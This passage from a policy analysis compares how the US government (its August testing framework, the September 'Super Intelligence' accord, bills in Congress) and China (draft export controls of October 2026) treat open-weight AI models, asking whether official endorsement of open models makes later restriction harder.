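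The ceiling would also have conflicted with the endorsement more directly than any of the measures against Chinese models. The Action Plan called for "leading" American open models, but under the ceiling they could at best have tied for the lead. The proposal was circulating a year after the plan, which suggests that the White House's praise had not ruled out restrictions on American models. But the framework of 4 August contained no such ceiling, and the administration instead left American open models untested.

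### How the September accord applies to open developers

The next commitment did include companies that publish open models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

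1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement.

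These four layers do not distinguish between open and closed models. They also cover biology and chemistry, while the August framework measures only hacking. On paper, then, Nvidia and Meta accepted broader checks in September than the White House had asked of any open developer in August.

The first layer is hard to apply to an open model after release, because Nvidia or Meta can no longer monitor it. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a response to that summer's incidents. A developer of open models can keep that promise during its own tests, but not for copies that others modify. For open models, the useful part of the accord is the audit, if it finishes before publication and someone is willing to delay the release.

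The White House set deadlines for the six companies when its AI task force met them on 3 December. Each must have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding when he signed it, and its text says that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law.

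Several important open developers did not sign the accord, including Reflection AI and Moonshot. No Chinese laboratory signed it, and the best open models in 2026 came from China, so the audits will mostly cover companies whose open models are not the most capable available.

### Trump's remarks and the bills in Congress

Trump's position shifted several times that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed the accord, and on 4 October he announced the task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation".

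He was talking about AI in general, and his remarks don't show what he thought about open models. They do show that a president can go from dismissing a danger to signing an agreement about it in fifteen days, though in 2026 Trump went no further than voluntary promises. An official who wanted to restrict an open model that autumn would have had to overcome both Trump's dislike of regulation and his government's endorsement of open models, and his dislike of regulation was probably the larger obstacle.

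Congress had stronger proposals, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, told Nolan that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the August framework had put it. A civilian agency working in public would have to state whether its rules covered open models, and both companies and critics could dispute its answer, while under the August framework only the participating companies could do so.

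The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much broader. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Because the bill defines what it bans by a system's traits, it would presumably apply to both open and closed models. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

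### How close open models have come

The reported threshold matters only if open models can reach it, and estimates of their lag suggest they were close by December. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier. Anthropic first shared a version of Mythos in April 2026, so by that estimate open models would match it between August and November. GPT-5.6 went to approved partners on 26 June, so they would match it between late October 2026 and late January 2027.

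This is a rough guide, and K3's test result suggests it may be too early for hacking. Dahlkamp and colleagues also reported in August that open models did not yet match the top American ones. According to PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, developers of two Chinese open models released in July said the models came close to the best American ones in performance. Because developers have an interest in saying this, the government testers' result for K3 deserves more weight. In early December the best open models were still Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, and apparently no public test had shown an open model matching GPT-5.6 at hacking.

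The first open model to cross the threshold will therefore probably be Chinese, and its developer will not submit it to a voluntary American test. When an American open model later reaches the same level, its developer could argue that restricting it would only help China, because an equally capable model is already free to download. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, had already told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If officials accept the argument, the danger threshold will work in practice like the parity ceiling, and what American companies may publish will again depend on what Chinese companies have released.

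### Lock-in or a threshold not yet met

There is a fairly strong case that the exemption reflects a threshold open models had not yet met. They were weaker than the best closed models in August, and none had caused a public disaster. Officials told companies at the first briefing that the exemption might change, and eight days later they were reportedly preparing to change it. Officials do not usually reconsider a policy so quickly once it has become hard to reverse. The clause protecting open models covers them only "once they've been released", in Axios's paraphrase, so it leaves room for tests before release.

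The definition of a covered model suggests that officials were not simply waiting for open models to become dangerous. A covered model has to be both closed and state of the art. If every open model was below the state of the art in August, the second condition already excluded them all, and the word "closed" made no difference. It will make a difference once an open model is capable enough to otherwise qualify, because it will then keep that model out of the tests. Officials may have added the word to reassure the companies that had campaigned in July, or to make plain that they wanted more American open models.

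Both of those explanations involve industry pressure or industrial policy, and either could account for the exemption without the 2025 endorsement. The endorsement had survived as policy, since Cairncross was repeating its main argument a year later, but it had not spread far through the government. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found that the national security technology strategy the White House published in August names 15 critical technologies and 12 subfields of AI but does not mention open weights in its 24 pages. The strategy's lists are not exhaustive, so the omission proves little on its own. But if the endorsement had strongly influenced the agencies, it would be odd to leave open models out of a list that includes crypto.

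The exemption looks like a minor concession that officials could withdraw, and there has not yet been a fair test of whether endorsement makes open models harder to restrict. A voluntary 30-day review would burden open developers little, and some of them want it, so adding them to the framework would reveal little about how hard it would be to stop a release. The delay should worry people who favour early restriction. If officials really planned in August to add open models at the level of GPT-5.6, they had perhaps two to five months before one arrived. Nearly four months have passed without any public sign of a change.

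## China's 2026 move from promoting open models to controlling exports

The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so Beijing, unlike Washington, could stop their developers before they published. The Chinese government had also promoted open models more concretely than the Trump administration had. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover some of them. This makes China the closest available test of whether an endorsement makes later restriction harder, although the proposal is so lenient toward open releases that the test is only partial.

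### How Beijing came to support open models

China's 2021 five-year plan encouraged companies to open their software's source code. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, extended this policy to AI in its "AI+" plan, which promised support for open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open projects.

Chinese companies began releasing open models before the government promoted them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, when Washington cut off their access to the most powerful chips and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, two years before the "AI+" plan. By 2026, Chinese laboratories had organised around open development and rapid deployment, with steady government support, according to *Two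 Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. That support probably increased a stake in openness that the companies already had.

Open models are also useful in diplomacy. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes how Chinese officials present them as a global public good. The "AI+" plan aimed to help poorer countries build AI capabilities. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points to a Chinese academic article that is fairly explicit about the conditions attached to this offer.

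Xi Jinping gave the most prominent endorsement. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries had a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source. He also warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The Action Plan's section on open models had no such warning. Chinese officials who wanted restrictions could therefore cite Xi's speech as easily as their opponents could.

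Officials were already discussing restrictions when Xi spoke. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was barring public release. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, described a proposal with simple licences for weaker models, closer control of stronger ones, and harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. The research firm Trivium China noted that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their spread in the United States.

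### The draft of 16 October

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. Exporters may not send a prohibited technology abroad and need a licence for a restricted one. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, relay the Commerce Ministry's explanation of revisions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology for finding software flaws.

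More detail came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, whose post Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises:

- **Data.** The ministries would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size.
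- **Scale and ability.** Other large models reach the catalogue's limits if they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten for capability.
- **Use.** Agents above a set performance level would need a licence. Exporters could not send abroad agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

The US had used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations in its AI Diffusion Rule, but only for closed models. A successor to K3 of the same size would exceed the Chinese parameter limit. A model can drop out of the top ten because rivals improve, without becoming any safer, so the top-ten criterion is a better measure of China's technical lead than of danger.

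### What counts as an export

The ministry's test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table applies the ministry's explanation to a large model on the restricted list.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export |
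| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |

China's definition of an export is nearly the reverse of the American position in June, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated browser access to Anthropic's models as an export while published weights stayed outside the rules. The Chinese definition makes more sense for anyone worried about releases that cannot be undone.

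Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would stay outside the controls. But the Chinese ministry counts open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that get an automatic licence, so the developer of a listed model would apparently have to file before publishing it. The ministry promises near-immediate approval, using a phrase that roughly means "file and export". American export law also excludes public technology, but an American developer can publish weights without telling anyone.

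Automatic licensing does not cover prohibited technologies, so much will depend on how officials classify a general model that can also write malicious code. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) highlighted the overlap, because Z.ai's latest model was available to download while the draft's rules on AI hacking tools were still pending.

A registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the ministry's website, according to the official questions and answers in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control, including deals already under way.

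Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. The two previous revisions took about a year and about six months to go from draft to final text, so the interim duty could last well into 2027.

### Whether open releases will change much

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October paper by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be shifting from its long support for open-weight models. The paper is about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign government. Some governments turned to Chinese open models because nobody could switch them off, and Washington gave them more reason to do so in June. Under the draft, they would keep the models they have, but a Chinese ministry could decide whether they get the next ones.

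Others had reason to expect little change. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had expected Chinese developers to be forced to switch to closed models ever since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Open releases had nonetheless continued, he noted. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts called the list necessary but thought it would not impede international exchange. Yuyuan Tantian assured AI companies that they could continue business "as usual".

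The early evidence supports them. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters's questions. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, pointed out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. The approval therefore made no visible difference to them.

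The account's use of "obtained" is a little odd, though, because the interim rule requires companies to register, and a company that has only registered would not normally be said to have "obtained" any rights. If officials treat registration as permission, they can refuse permission. DeepSeek and MiniMax were also easy cases, since nobody had publicly called either company's planned releases dangerous.

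Chinese developers appear to have published nothing like the American industry's open letter of July, but they may still have objected to some proposals. Any objections would have come up in the consultations that the ministry reported holding with research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before it published the draft. Between July and October, the reported options went from possibly barring public release to approving it automatically. The companies may have persuaded the ministry to drop the stricter version, or officials may never have seriously intended it.

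### Why Beijing acted without an incident

No public disaster involving a Chinese model preceded the draft, so the reversal argument does not explain it. The ministry's stated reason is misuse. It warned that non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and it wanted AI to stay under human control. These concerns are probably sincere, though they may not be the full explanation. According to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. In September, China and the United States had also agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

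Concern about misuse doesn't explain the rest of the draft well. A developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign company's servers, but only an automatic licence to publish the same model for anyone to download, including criminals. A ministry worried mainly about hackers would put the stricter requirement on publication.

Commercial advantage explains more of the controls than concern about hacking does. The same announcement covers solar panels and gene therapies, which are of no use to hackers, and the ministry promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Analysts in the Global Times report spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. A foreign customer who installs a listed model under contract may also get engineers' help and unpublished technical details, which an ordinary licence would let officials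 review.

Rivalry with Washington is harder to separate from commercial advantage. The ministry called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country, but pointed out that every major economy controls exports to some degree. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added content-recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. Adding leading AI models would give it similar bargaining power in disputes over chips.

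Fear of misuse most likely explains the entries on hacking, and industrial strategy most of the others. Whatever the motive, officials did not wait for harm before proposing limits on a technology that their leader had praised three months earlier.

### Whether the endorsement shaped the controls

China offers better evidence of an endorsement influencing a later restriction than the American disputes of 2026 do, because Chinese officials stated the link themselves. The ministry cited two considerations for the AI entries, safety and encouraging open source, and it presented the automatic licences as support for an open-source ecosystem.

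But the same automatic licences cover Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, chip production abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry also promised further help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Open source is one of several listed activities that extend Chinese companies' reach. The endorsement and the lenient treatment may therefore come from the same strategy, and the ministry might have written much the same rules if Xi had never mentioned openness.

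The lenient treatment would also be easy to withdraw. Once developers have to file before they publish, officials could replace automatic approval with a real review by changing the licence conditions, without having to create a new system after an attack. Xi's endorsement may have softened the first version of the controls, but it did not stop officials from setting up a system they could later tighten.

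Whether officials would tighten the controls in time depends on testing. "File and export" leaves no time to examine a model, and training operations and parameter counts are poor guides to what it can do. CNAS warned in July that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgments would be wrong, and that a dangerous open model allowed through by a badly set threshold would spread worldwide. The controls don't cover K3 because it is already public.

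### How far the comparison with Washington goes

Chinese companies cannot realistically challenge a licence requirement for publishing weights in court on free-speech grounds, and no opposition party will campaign for them. The legal obstacles that an American restriction would face therefore do not explain why the draft is mild. Officials can also stop a release without leaving a public trace, for example by privately asking Z.ai to hold back a model. The number and quality of Chinese open releases over the next year will therefore be better evidence of how tightly China restricts open models than the final text of the catalogue.

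Official praise for open models probably also has different effects in China. A Chinese ministry has to justify its rules as carrying out Xi's wishes, and it cannot count on a new party taking power. His call for openness may therefore constrain his subordinates more than the Action Plan constrained American officials. It hardly constrains Xi himself, who could declare that security now comes first without facing voters or a critical press.

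The two governments' measures also targeted different groups. Those that Washington considered in July would have fallen mainly on American users of foreign models, who were numerous and free to complain. Beijing's controls fall on a handful of developers that depend on the government's goodwill, and the users who would lose most from stricter controls live in other countries.
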